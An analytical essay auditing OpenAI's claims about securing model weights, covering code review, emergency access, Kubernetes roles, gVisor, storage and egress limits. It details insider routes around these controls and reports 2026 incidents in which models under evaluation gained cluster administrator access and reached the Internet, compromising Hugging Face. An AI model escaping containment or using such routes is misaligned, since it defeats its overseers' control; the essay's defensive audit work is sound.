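The second approval rule depends on *infrastructure as code*, which Packt's *Securing deployments* defines as managing infrastructure through machine-readable definition files rather than manual configuration. To create a storage account, an engineer writes a few lines describing the account and who may open it, instead of clicking through Azure's control panel. Software then creates the account to match. According to O'Reilly's *Software Engineering Practices for Infrastructure*, machines are treated as software so that the working practices of software development apply to them too.

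One of OpenAI's practices is code review, which can protect the rules on who has access to the weights. Suppose an engineer wants to give herself permission to read them. She would add her name to the file that lists who may open the storage, then propose the change. Her colleagues would see the added line, and she couldn't merge it into the deployment branch without their approval. The *pipeline*, the automated system that tests and applies changes, would alter the real permissions only after the merge.

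Spradlin and colleagues consider almost exactly this attack, in which someone changes the access list of a cloud storage bucket to copy the data. In their remedy, the company treats the access list as configuration that needs review, and allows only the deployment process to change the bucket's settings. Otherwise, an engineer could skip review and edit the permission by hand. They add that the remedy fails if two insiders work together or if an attacker has taken over several accounts.

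OpenAI claims the first part fairly clearly, but doesn't say that it prevents people from changing settings by hand. It says its pipeline enforces the expected configuration on every change to the infrastructure, "usually multiple times per day". If so, the pipeline should soon undo an unauthorised manual change to any setting it manages. This is a useful safeguard against settings that drift over months, but a weaker one against theft, because an engineer who opened the storage at noon might have until the evening to copy the files.

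Some settings may also be kept outside the files. Temporary grants from AccessManager presumably change too often for anyone to merge each one as code, so the pipeline would have to leave them unchanged. OpenAI hasn't said where it keeps AccessManager's policies, so it's unclear whether the review rule protects them.

The pipeline is an attractive target because it needs powerful credentials to make changes. OpenAI says it restricts who can create, access or trigger infrastructure pipelines, to protect the secrets available to them. It says it also restricts who can reach the machines that run them. These restrictions address a problem that the merge rule does not. A pipeline often tests a proposed change before anyone approves it, which means running code that the proposer wrote. An engineer could include a test that prints the pipeline's credentials and obtain them before anyone reviewed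 the change.

Spradlin and colleagues therefore recommend running such code in a separate environment without access to signing keys or other special privileges. OpenAI's restriction limits how many people could try the attack, but it would not necessarily stop someone allowed to trigger the pipeline.

They make two further recommendations worth asking OpenAI about. The first is to list every way an administrator could make a change without review, such as reconfiguring the pipeline directly or logging in to its machines, and find a way to block each one. The second is to have the destination check what it receives, so that a cluster would refuse any software without proof that it came through the official pipeline, whoever sent it. OpenAI's June post doesn't mention such a check.

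Review also depends on the reviewer understanding what a change does. A reviewer can easily question a line that adds an engineer to a storage account's access list. But the engineer might instead add herself to a harmless-sounding group that a different file allows to read that storage. A reviewer who sees only the changed line could approve it without realizing that it gives her access.

Only someone with access to OpenAI's internal systems could check the merge claim, but it would be one of the easier claims to check. Common code-hosting services can require a set number of approvals before a merge. An auditor would export the deployment branch's settings, the list of people who can override them, and the merge history with reviewers' names. A merge that nobody but its author had approved would contradict the claim under any definition of "multi-party", unless OpenAI could show an approved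 exception. By contrast, OpenAI's statement that it has "invested in securing" its pipelines cannot be checked as written, because almost any spending would make it true.

### William Saunders's testimony

An approval rule doesn't stop someone who can get around it. William Saunders, who spent three years as a member of technical staff at OpenAI before leaving, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he says there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

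Saunders resigned in February 2024, according to the hearing record that Hendrix published as *Transcript* (2024). His statement therefore covers roughly early 2021 to February 2024. That period ends a few months before OpenAI published the post, so the statement is not evidence about the controls in place on 5 June.

Saunders gave this evidence under oath and had worked at OpenAI, so it deserves some weight. But he was also a public critic of the company, and his research there was on understanding and controlling AI systems, not security. He doesn't identify the vulnerabilities, say when OpenAI fixed them, or claim that anyone used them.

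His account and the post could both be true. OpenAI may have fixed the vulnerabilities, or introduced the approval rule, in the months between. Or the rule may already have been in force while the vulnerabilities existed. In that case, OpenAI could truthfully have said that access "requires" approval because the official route required it, even though hundreds of people had an unofficial route that didn't.

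If somebody bypassed the approval system, the approval log would show nothing wrong, because that person would never have submitted a request. To detect the bypass, an auditor would have to compare the storage system's record of who read which files with the access grants in force at the time, and look for reads that no grant covered.

Saunders also told the senators that "maintaining research velocity" was a goal at OpenAI, and that the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. This is directly relevant to approvals because their main drawback is delay. OpenAI also says it wants to preserve velocity while securing its pipelines, which supports his claim that velocity was a priority but not his view that the company put it ahead of security.

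OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly answered the claim about vulnerabilities. The closest thing to an answer is in the report on its voluntary commitments from five months later, where OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had started investing in security years before ChatGPT and that its investments included "insider threat safeguards". That passage didn't mention Saunders or describe a fix. Both statements can be true, since a company can spend heavily on security for years and still have serious vulnerabilities.

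### Emergency access

OpenAI may also need a legitimate way to act without approval. A faulty update could break the approval service and lock out everyone who could repair it, or an engineer might have to act at night when no approver is awake. Many companies keep a *breakglass* mechanism for such cases, named after the glass on a fire alarm. Barrett and colleagues define it as a mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely.

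The outage of 11 December 2024, which mostly affected the systems that serve customers, shows what can happen when engineers have no emergency way into a system. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) gives the timeline. Someone merged a change at 2:23 in the afternoon, and by 3:20 the pipeline had applied it to every cluster. Engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, but the change had overloaded the administrative part of Kubernetes, which they needed to undo it, so they couldn't get in. The last clusters recovered at 7:38. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) compares this to Facebook's 2021 outage, when engineers had similar trouble.

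The timeline also shows a drawback of managing machines through code. A pipeline that applies reviewed changes quickly and consistently will do the same with a bad change that reviewers missed. Here the change had passed tests on a smaller cluster, where the problem didn't appear. OpenAI promised to phase in all later configuration changes to its infrastructure, which would give engineers more time to notice a malicious change as well as a faulty one.

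OpenAI admitted that it had no mechanism to guarantee access during the December overload, and promised emergency "break-glass" mechanisms that would let engineers reach the Kubernetes servers "in any circumstances". A missing approval wasn't what kept engineers out, so the new mechanism need not skip approvals. But if it has to work when the approval service or Entra ID is down, it can't depend on either. Some people would then have a permanent route into the clusters that the ordinary approval rules don't govern.

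Google's engineers suggest several ways to make such a route safer. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it to the team that keeps the service running, monitor every use and test it regularly. For some systems, they would allow it only from particular rooms with extra physical security. Spradlin and colleagues want every emergency deployment to raise an alarm and be audited quickly. They also want such deployments to be rare, because an attacker's use is hard to spot among dozens of legitimate ones. This is a real concern, because an attacker who can cause an outage can also create the excuse for emergency access.

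OpenAI doesn't mention emergency access in the June post, apart from its general remark about exceptions with compensating controls. An auditor checking either approval rule should ask who holds emergency access to the research environment, whether it lets them read the model weights, when they last used it and who reviewed each use. Repairing a cluster rarely requires reading the weights, so OpenAI could exclude weight storage from the emergency permissions. But this wouldn't protect the weights if an engineer with full control of a cluster could start a program with the same permissions as a training job.

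## Isolating workloads with Kubernetes and gVisor

An engineer who doesn't have full control of a research cluster may still be able to start a program that can read the model weights. OpenAI therefore has to control both who can open the storage and what people and programs can make the cluster do. In June 2024 OpenAI described three layers of control: role-based access control (RBAC) inside Kubernetes, admission policies, and gVisor, a tool that separates a program from the operating system of the machine it runs on.

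### How a cluster starts a program

Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster is a *node*. A *container* is a program packaged with the files it needs and given a restricted view of the node. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called *pods*, though many pods hold only one container. Administrators can divide a cluster into compartments called *namespaces*, which hold pods and the settings and passwords those pods use. The *control plane* is the software that receives requests and decides which node runs each pod. It failed in the outage of December 2024.

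To run an experiment, a researcher asks the control plane to create a pod. The control plane checks her identity and whether RBAC lets her create pods in the requested namespace. It then checks the pod itself against admission policies, for example to see whether the pod would have control over the node. If the pod passes, the control plane assigns it to a node, which starts the container with or without gVisor.

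### Narrow roles with wide powers

A Kubernetes role lists actions, such as "create" or "delete", and the kinds of object they apply to. Administrators assign roles to people and to *service accounts*, the identities under which pods run. OpenAI writes that role-based access control (RBAC) policies protect its research workloads "to adhere to least-privilege principles". Least privilege is harder to achieve than it sounds because some permissions include others that the role doesn't list.

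Suppose a new researcher has a role that only lets her create pods in a namespace for model evaluations. It doesn't include permission to read passwords, storage or weights. But according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, permission to create pods implicitly gives access to the secrets in the namespace, because a pod can load them. A pod can also run as any service account there. If the evaluation programs use a service account that can read weights from Azure storage, the researcher could create a pod that runs as this account and copies the weights. The storage request would come from an authorised identity, and she would have bypassed AccessManager and its multi-party approval.

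Kubernetes recommends using separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust, and treating boundaries within a namespace as weak. OpenAI may do this, but it hasn't published how it divides its clusters. It says it keeps passwords and similar secrets in key management services. This leaves fewer secrets for a pod to find in the namespace, but it doesn't close the route in the example, which depends on borrowing an identity.

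The same guidance describes several other permissions that are wider than they look:

- Permission to "list" secrets reveals what they contain, because the list includes the contents.
- A role with a wildcard covers every type of object in the cluster, including types that someone adds later.
- Permission to "get" a node's proxy looks read-only, but it lets the holder run commands in every pod on that node. These commands bypass both the audit log and the admission policies. Kubernetes strengthened its warning about this in January 2026, so a careful administrator could have missed the danger in 2024.
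- Members of one built-in administrators' group skip all RBAC checks, and changing their roles doesn't remove that power.

An attacker with full control of a cluster can rewrite its roles and policies, making the other controls inside it ineffective. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents under evaluation gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster in July 2026.

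Checking the RBAC claim requires access to OpenAI's systems. An auditor would export every role and assignment, then list what each service account can access in Azure, which the Kubernetes files alone may not show. The auditor could also use an ordinary researcher's account to try to start a harmless pod as the most powerful service account in each namespace. A wildcard giving an ordinary researcher's role every permission would contradict "least-privilege" on any reasonable reading. Smaller excesses would be open to argument, since OpenAI decides what each task needs.

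### Which pods may start

Admission controllers intercept requests to the control plane after the RBAC check and can reject or change them. OpenAI writes that its policies "set a security baseline for workloads, controlling container privileges and network access", but it doesn't publish the baseline.

Kubernetes' *Security* documentation describes three ready-made levels that a company can adopt:

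- *Privileged* has no restrictions, so a pod can bypass the usual isolation between containers and the node.
- *Baseline* blocks the known ways for a pod to gain extra privileges. Among other things, a pod can't use the node's own network connection or open directories on the node's disk.
- *Restricted* adds that programs can't run as root, the all-powerful user, and must give up nearly all special privileges.

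OpenAI's "security baseline" may be the level that Kubernetes calls Baseline, a stricter one, or a looser set of rules that OpenAI wrote itself. Kubernetes's ready-made levels do little to limit network access beyond keeping pods off the node's own connection and ports, so OpenAI would need additional rules to restrict it further.

A policy must also be set to "enforce" mode for Kubernetes to reject pods that break its rules. In "audit" mode, Kubernetes starts the pod and records the violation in the log, and in "warn" mode it starts the pod and shows the user a warning. These two modes are useful for finding out what a new rule would break, but a company that used only them would not block any pods that violated its baseline.

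Administrators can exempt users or namespaces from the check. The Kubernetes project warns against exempting controllers, the built-in programs that create pods on users' behalf, because anyone who can submit a job through an exempt controller then avoids the check. Labels on a namespace set its policy level, so anyone who can edit them may be able to loosen the policy.

A research cluster probably needs some exemptions. Kubernetes has no standard level between Baseline and Privileged, because programs that need more than Baseline allows tend to need specific things. A team whose job needs one extra privilege can write a custom policy or choose Privileged, which has no restrictions and takes less work. OpenAI had the skill to write custom policies, since by 2021 it was running its own admission service, which looked up the team of the person submitting a job and changed the job so that it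 could run on that team's machines. That service was for sharing out capacity, so it is not evidence of a security baseline.

Only someone with access to OpenAI's clusters can check the admission claim. An auditor would ask for the admission settings, the labels on each namespace and the list of exemptions. Kubernetes can also report how many requests were exempt, and a high number would mean the baseline covers less than OpenAI's wording suggests. The simplest test is to use an ordinary researcher's account to submit a harmless pod that requests full privileges in each namespace. If the pod started without an approved exception, the claim would be false for that namespace.

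OpenAI could probably publish the level it enforces at little risk. The Kubernetes levels are public, and an intruder with a researcher's account could discover the rules by trying to create a few pods, although the rejections might alert someone.

### Sharing a kernel

A running pod's separation from the rest of the node depends on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open files or send data, using requests called *system calls*. Ordinary containers on a node share its kernel, which hides each container's files and processes from the others.

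If the kernel shared by a node's containers has a bug, a malicious program can make a system call that triggers it, take control of the node, and read the data of every other container there. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw that let an attacker's program gain control of system memory by using several threads at once. Administrators can block some system calls, but a program needs others to function, and any of those may have a bug.

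A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls the virtual machine but not the physical computer underneath. Reaching the physical computer requires a second flaw, in the virtualisation software.

gVisor, which Google developed, takes a different approach. According to gVisor's developers, it intercepts a program's system calls and answers them with its own reimplementation of Linux. For example, if a program asks for its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table without involving the node's kernel. For other requests it has to make system calls itself, but it makes only a limited set and never passes on the program's call directly.

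| | Ordinary container | Container in gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the program's system calls | The node's kernel, shared with other containers | gVisor's own kernel, one for each sandbox | A separate Linux kernel |
| What an attacker must break to control the machine underneath | The node's kernel | gVisor, then the node's kernel | The virtualisation software, usually after the separate kernel |
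| Main cost | Little | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work | Memory, and a full kernel to start each time |

Engineers disagree about how gVisor compares with a virtual machine. gVisor's introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". But its *Security Model* argues that virtualisation hardware alone doesn't make a system safer, because much depends on what the underlying machine exposes.

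In a talk on 1 July 2026, reported by The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued for *microVMs*, stripped-down virtual machines, as the way to run code written by AI agents. He pointed out that an attacker could break gVisor first and then the node. An attacker can chain flaws against a virtual machine too, and Bhardwaj accepted that escape remained possible, but he considered such a chain substantially harder. His talk suggests that by 2026 gVisor was no longer OpenAI's main choice for this kind of work.

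### One job to a machine

The risk from a shared kernel depends on what else runs on the node. In its 2021 post on running 7,500 nodes, OpenAI explained that a large training job works best with all of a node's hardware, so for many workloads a single pod filled the node. The nodes were virtual machines in Azure. A large job therefore had a virtual machine almost to itself, and an attacker who broke out of its container would have found little additional data.

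This arrangement makes the weakness of containers less serious for OpenAI than for a company whose customers share machines, but it doesn't remove the risk. Kubernetes' documentation warns that a skilled attacker who controls a node can use the node's permissions to reach workloads elsewhere in the cluster. OpenAI also described the arrangement as a way to improve speed, not security, and smaller experiments may well have shared nodes.

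The boundaries between the pods of one large job were probably weak. A new job could create many hundreds of pods at once, and in the biggest jobs the pods communicated directly over SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines. An attacker inside one pod might have been able to use those connections to enter the others without exploiting a flaw in the kernel.

In January 2021, OpenAI's clusters couldn't communicate with one another. OpenAI said this was to keep a failure in one cluster from spreading, but the separation would also have slowed an intruder who had taken over a single cluster. It would have been less effective against someone using a researcher's hijacked connection, because researchers could reach every cluster through a central hub. OpenAI may have changed this setup before June 2024.

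### What gVisor costs a training job

Intercepting system calls takes time. gVisor (2021), an account of how the Chinese financial technology company Ant used the software, put the overhead at about 800 nanoseconds for each intercepted call, compared with 70 for an ordinary one. If a program computed for one microsecond (1,000 nanoseconds) between calls, each cycle would take 1,800 nanoseconds instead of 1,070, or 68% longer. If it computed for a millisecond between calls, the difference would be less than 0.1%.

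The overhead therefore depends on the workload. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no penalty for pure computation. gVisor's *Production guide* advises against sandboxing every application and says file access usually slows down the most, followed by networking. Large training jobs do a lot of both, since they read a great deal of data and constantly exchange results between nodes.

OpenAI's jobs also need direct access to hardware. In 2021, they used GPUDirect, which lets a GPU communicate directly with the network card. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for Google's gVisor service, lists RDMA, a way for machines to read each other's memory over a network, among the GPU features that may not work natively. Support was even more limited when OpenAI was building the systems it described. A year before the June post, gVisor (2023) called its GPU support "not generalized" and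 had tested only some workloads on four GPU models.

OpenAI's largest training jobs therefore very probably ran without gVisor in June 2024. OpenAI could have adapted the software, but it doesn't say that it did.

gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that when gVisor runs a GPU program, it forwards supported requests to the node's NVIDIA driver with few checks. A sandboxed program may therefore be able to reach a bug in the driver code that handles those requests, although gVisor still protects the rest of the node's kernel.

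gVisor also can't protect data that a program legitimately holds. If an attacker takes over a training job through a malicious software library, the weights are already inside the sandbox with him. gVisor's developers make the same point about a trusted database, where a sandbox may bring minimal benefit because an attacker has no need to break out. gVisor can stop him from moving on to the node, but OpenAI needs other controls to stop him from sending the weights away.

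gVisor is more useful for code that should never have access to the weights. For example, researchers may ask a model to write a program and then run the program to see whether it works. A sandbox lets them do this without trusting what the model wrote, provided that they also secure any service the program can contact.

### "Some higher-risk tasks"

OpenAI wrote that it uses gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks", which may refer to running a model's own code. The phrase could mean that OpenAI regarded certain tasks as higher-risk and ran all of them in gVisor, or that it ran only some of its higher-risk tasks there. The sentence would be literally true even if OpenAI used gVisor for only two small test programs.

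Only someone with access to the cluster could check the claim that OpenAI used gVisor. Kubernetes has no standard marker for a sandboxed pod, so an auditor would ask for the cluster's runtime classes, which select the software that runs a container, and for a list of the pods that used each class. The auditor could then test whether a class called "gvisor" uses gVisor by starting a pod with it and reading the kernel log. gVisor's log contains invented messages, such as "Committing treasure map to memory", that an ordinary Linux kernel wouldn't produce.

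An auditor cannot check from OpenAI's account whether gVisor covered the right tasks, because OpenAI does not give the rule it used to classify them. With that rule, the auditor could look for tasks that met it but ran in ordinary containers. The auditor also cannot check OpenAI's conclusion that its approach "ensures robust security", because OpenAI sets no standard for "robust".

In August 2026 OpenAI published a clearer rule, writing that it now requires stronger isolation for workloads that run model-generated or otherwise untrusted code, and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. An auditor could check a list of workloads against this rule, but would also need to ask what OpenAI accepts as "stronger", because the rule doesn't specify gVisor, virtual machines or any other technology. The word "now" suggests that some of these workloads had been running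 with weaker isolation, although OpenAI had described gVisor as part of its defences more than two years earlier.

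## Storing model weights and limiting outbound traffic

To steal model weights, someone must be able to read the files and send them elsewhere. In June 2024, OpenAI described controls on both. It stored weights behind Azure's access checks and private links, and it blocked outbound traffic from its research environment except to a list of permitted destinations, called an *allowlist*.

### From storage to accelerator memory

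OpenAI keeps research weights in Azure storage accounts, which hold files on a cloud provider's disks and serve them over a network. Suppose a researcher wants to continue training from yesterday's saved state. In a typical Azure setup, this happens:

1. Her job starts in a pod and gets a token from Entra ID for the service account it runs under.
2. The job looks up the storage account's name and receives a private network address, so its request stays off the public Internet.
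3. The storage service checks the token, and then checks whether that identity may read the file.
4. The service decrypts the file as it comes off the disk and sends it over an encrypted connection.
5. The node decrypts what arrives and puts it in ordinary memory. It may also keep a copy on its local disk, so that a restart is quicker.
6. The job copies the weights into the memory of the accelerators, usually splitting them among many chips because a large model doesn't fit on one.

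The accelerators then read the weights constantly, and the job regularly writes new saved states back to storage.

A thief who takes over the running job doesn't have to get past steps 1 to 3, as he would if he went to the storage account directly, because the job has already passed those checks.

### Azure's access check

OpenAI writes that storage for research weights requires "authentication and authorization through Azure". If this means Entra ID, each request comes from a named person or service account. AccessManager can set that identity's permission to expire, and the storage log can record what the identity read.

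Azure storage accounts can also accept other credentials. Each account comes with two secret keys, and a program with either one can read everything in the account without identifying itself to Entra ID. The holder can also create signed links, which let anyone who has them open particular files until a set date. Both methods are arguably authentication through Azure, so OpenAI's sentence would be true if the company used them.

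An account key would undermine much of the approval process, because it keeps working after a researcher's grant expires, until somebody replaces it, and the log doesn't show who used it. Azure lets customers turn these keys off, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. This is one of the first settings an auditor should check.

### What a private link adds

A storage account normally has a public address, so anyone on the Internet can contact it, although they need a credential to read private files. If a credential leaks, anyone who obtains it can try it from anywhere. A private link gives the account an address inside the customer's network. If the customer also closes the public address, an attacker needs both the credential and access to that network.

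In Azure, adding a private link doesn't close the public address, which takes a separate step. OpenAI writes that its links "reduce exposure to the Internet", which would be true whether or not it had also closed the public address. A tester with OpenAI's permission could find out by trying a valid credential from outside the network.

Private links do little against an attacker who is already on the internal network. OpenAI says it relies on "modern VPN technology" for its research environments. A VPN is an encrypted connection that can place a researcher's laptop on the internal network, so an attacker who hijacks the laptop while it is connected can get onto that network too.

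The private links also help OpenAI restrict outbound traffic. If a cluster reached its storage over the Internet, OpenAI would need a rule permitting connections to Azure's storage service. A broad version of that rule would also permit connections to other Azure customers' storage accounts, which could include one opened by a thief. A private link leads to a single account, so OpenAI can drop the broad rule. This is presumably what OpenAI means when it says the links help keep the allowlist short. It uses them only "where offered", however, so an outside service without a private link still needs an entry on the list.

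### Credentials in a key management service

OpenAI says it uses key management services for sensitive data such as credentials, secrets and service accounts. A program that needs a database password proves its identity to the service and receives the password when it runs. Engineers don't have to write the password into the code, where many colleagues could read it, and if it leaks, they can replace it in one place. The service can also log each retrieval.

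Once the program has the password, an attacker who controls the program has it too. Key management services can avoid this problem for some encryption keys by doing the calculation themselves and returning only the result, but this doesn't work for a password that the program has to send to another system.

OpenAI describes using key management services for credentials and does not mention keys for model weights. Because these services often hold the keys that encrypt files, readers could easily mistake this passage for a claim about encrypting weights.

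### What encryption protects against

OpenAI doesn't mention encrypting model weights in the June 2024 post. This is surprising, since a month earlier it had proposed keeping them encrypted until they reached the accelerator. But the stored files were very likely encrypted, because Azure Storage automatically encrypts everything customers write to it, and customers can't turn this off. OpenAI may have thought the feature too ordinary to mention.

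OpenAI's 2026 governance framework does list encryption "at rest and in transit" among the protections for unreleased weights. Encryption *at rest* protects files on a disk from someone who obtains the disk without going through the storage service, such as a thief in the data centre or the buyer of a badly wiped drive. Encryption *in transit* protects files from someone listening on the network between the storage and the node.

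Neither stops an authorised user, because the storage service automatically decrypts a file when a researcher with a valid grant asks for it. It does the same for an attacker using her account. An attacker who compromises a training job doesn't need to request the file, because the decrypted weights are already in the job's memory.

| Where the weights are | Usual encryption | Who can still copy them |
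|---|---|---|
| Disks of the storage service | At rest, by default | Anyone the service lets read the files |
| Network between storage and node | In transit | Anyone who controls either end |
| Local disk of a node | Depends on how the customer set up the machine | A program or administrator with access to that disk |
| Memory of the node and accelerators | Usually none | Anyone who controls the job, and usually anyone who controls the node |

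Microsoft manages the encryption keys by default, but a customer can use its own key, kept in a key management service. In an emergency, the customer can withdraw that key to make the stored files unreadable. Until the customer does so, the storage service decrypts files for every authorised reader. OpenAI did not specify either arrangement in the June post or the framework.

In a stricter design, OpenAI would encrypt the weights before storing them and release the key only to approved jobs. Stealing usable weights would then take more than one permission, because a researcher who could read the storage account would get only an encrypted file. OpenAI would still have to decide who could obtain the key or run code inside an approved job.

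OpenAI may have moved in this direction in August 2026, after concluding that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the controls OpenAI was introducing for its more capable models. The phrase could refer to new keys, encryption on accelerators or something else. Outsiders couldn't check whether the protections were "enhanced" unless OpenAI also disclosed what it had before.

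### Grading the storage claims

OpenAI lists the Azure access check and the private link under "may include", but the grades below treat them as plain statements.

| Claim | Grade | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage requires authentication and authorisation through Azure (2024) | Checkable only with access | Storage that lets anyone read weights without a credential |
| Weight storage has a private link into OpenAI's environment (2024) | Checkable only with access | An account that holds research weights and has no private link |
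| OpenAI uses key management services for credentials in its research infrastructure (2024) | Checkable only with access | Working passwords in code or cluster settings |
| Unreleased weights are encrypted at rest and in transit (2026) | Checkable only with access, although Azure's default supports part of it | An unencrypted copy on a disk, or an unencrypted transfer |

An auditor would first need a list of every place that holds weights, including local disks and any storage outside Azure. Without it, OpenAI could show a well-protected storage account while an old checkpoint sat in another. The list should come from a search of the storage itself, because a manual inventory would omit any copies people had forgotten.

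Microsoft could confirm many of the settings for accounts on Azure, but it wouldn't know which files contain weights unless OpenAI told it or it examined the files.

### Refusing traffic by default

OpenAI blocks all outbound traffic except to destinations on an allowlist, an approach it calls "deny-by-default". A blocklist would allow traffic to any destination not on it, so an attacker could get around it by registering a new website.

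By default, a Kubernetes pod may connect to anything the surrounding network lets it reach. An administrator can restrict this with a *network policy*, which selects a group of pods and lists the connections they may make. For example, she might first give every pod in a namespace a policy that permits no outbound connections, then add a policy that lets the evaluation pods reach one storage account.

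Several details can undermine such a setup:

- Kubernetes stores the policies, but a separate network plugin has to enforce them. If the installed plugin doesn't support them, they have no effect.
- When two policies apply to the same pod, it may make any connection that either permits. A strict policy therefore doesn't cancel a careless one.
- Standard policies use network addresses and port numbers, not website names. Many websites can share an address, so permitting one may permit others.
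- The policies govern pods. An attacker who takes over the node may be able to bypass them.

The last two are good reasons to have another control outside Kubernetes, such as a firewall at the edge of the network or a *proxy*, which makes connections on a program's behalf and can check the name of the site. OpenAI mentions "network policies" and "network controls", but doesn't say where it enforces them. If the allowlist existed only inside Kubernetes, anyone who took over a node might escape it. They would also have to get past a firewall if one enforced the same list.

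### Ways out that the rule permits

An allowlist limits where traffic can go but has little control over what it contains. Suppose OpenAI permits connections to an outside service where researchers log experiment results, and anyone can open an account there and upload files. An attacker inside a training job could upload weights to their own account, and the firewall would detect an encrypted connection to an approved site. It could flag an unusually large upload, but only if OpenAI had configured it to do so.

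A shared internal service can create a similar problem. Suppose one rule lets a job contact the service and another lets the service contact the Internet. Each rule looks reasonable, and the engineers who wrote them may never have spoken to each other. If the service can forward data, or an attacker can take it over, the two rules together let data leave the environment, even though the job never connects to a forbidden host.

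Files could also leave the research environment through employees' laptops. A researcher connected through the VPN might be able to copy a file to her own disk. Her laptop isn't an Internet destination, so this wouldn't necessarily break the rule OpenAI describes. Only the controls on the laptop can then stop her from sending the file elsewhere or copying it to a portable drive.

OpenAI's egress claim can therefore be true even if its limits on outbound traffic don't prevent exfiltration. The limits do make theft harder, because an attacker has to find an allowed destination that will accept the files instead of sending them straight to their own server. How much harder depends on which destinations are on the allowlist and what each one accepts. OpenAI has published neither, nor has it said how many entries the list has.

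### How long a theft would take

Weight files are large, which gives defenders an advantage they don't have when protecting passwords. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would take up one terabyte at two bytes per parameter.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it takes about 2 hours 13 minutes at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second and a little over 9 days at 10 megabits per second.

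| Outbound speed | One terabyte | The same model compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days 6 hours | 2 days 8 hours |

The last column assumes that the thief stores each parameter in half a byte, which usually leaves the model slightly worse but usable. The thief can also skip much of a saved state, which typically contains numbers needed to resume training but not to run the model.

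A speed limit on traffic to the Internet should interfere relatively little with researchers' work. Their jobs have to load weights quickly from storage but rarely have to send a whole model to an outside address. OpenAI could slow only the external connection and require separate approval for the occasional large transfer.

A limit on outbound traffic has to cover the whole environment. If each node may send 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls 100 nodes can send a different piece of the model from each and reach a total of 1 gigabit per second. If the entire environment could send only 10 gigabytes a day to destinations without special approval, sending one terabyte would take 100 days, however many nodes the thief used.

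Slowing a theft helps only if someone notices it. In August 2026, OpenAI said that when its system for monitoring AI models detected concerning activity, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the activity. If the same targets applied to a file transfer, it could run for an hour after detection. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy 450 gigabytes in that hour, nearly half of the uncompressed model or all of the compressed one. At 10 megabits per second, the thief would get 4.5 gigabytes.

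In its June 2024 post, OpenAI doesn't state a limit on the speed or volume of outbound traffic. In its 2026 framework, it describes access to model parameters through an interface as "rate limited". That may restrict how quickly someone can query the parameters, but it doesn't limit what may leave the network. OpenAI may have had an outbound limit all along, but it hasn't claimed one.

### The 2026 incidents and what changed

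In July 2026, despite the restrictions on outbound traffic, models that OpenAI was evaluating reached the Internet from its research environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models weren't instructed to target Hugging Face.

This is only indirect evidence about the theft of weights. A model can run code on one machine while its weights are on another, so a model that gets online may still have no access to its weights. But a network rule should block forbidden traffic whether a person or a model sends it. In its framework, published that May, OpenAI had listed "restricted egress by default" as a safeguard against insider threats.

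OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the Internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, stayed on hold after the pause.

On 18 August, OpenAI described the permanent changes. It had removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and added controls to isolate higher-risk workloads from the Internet. It had designed these controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service wouldn't be enough to reach the Internet or another internal network.

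The new standard is better than the one in the 2024 post because it requires OpenAI to consider what happens when a service fails. Even if every entry in an allowlist is correct, a single weak service can provide a way around it. A tester can check the new standard by taking control of one service and seeing what they can reach from it. However, OpenAI had only "started implementing" the new requirements, and many workloads involving Astra were still paused until it could move them to the stricter environments.

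Despite the changes, there was another failure on 20 September, when a model under development exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited access to the Internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL, dates the failure to 2 September, but other accounts agree on the 20th.

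In that case, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later. The work stopped only after two and a half hours, which is long enough to send a terabyte at 1 gigabit per second. The model had only limited access, so it could not necessarily have sent anything close to that much, but the delay shows that early detection doesn't guarantee that the work will stop quickly.

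OpenAI has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the same report. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it wouldn't necessarily interrupt an employee copying a file.

In October OpenAI went further and cut live Internet access from all training of its most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. OpenAI says the rule will remain until better safeguards are in place. The company also admits that complete isolation isn't yet possible, because tests still need some outside connections to run and to let staff monitor them.

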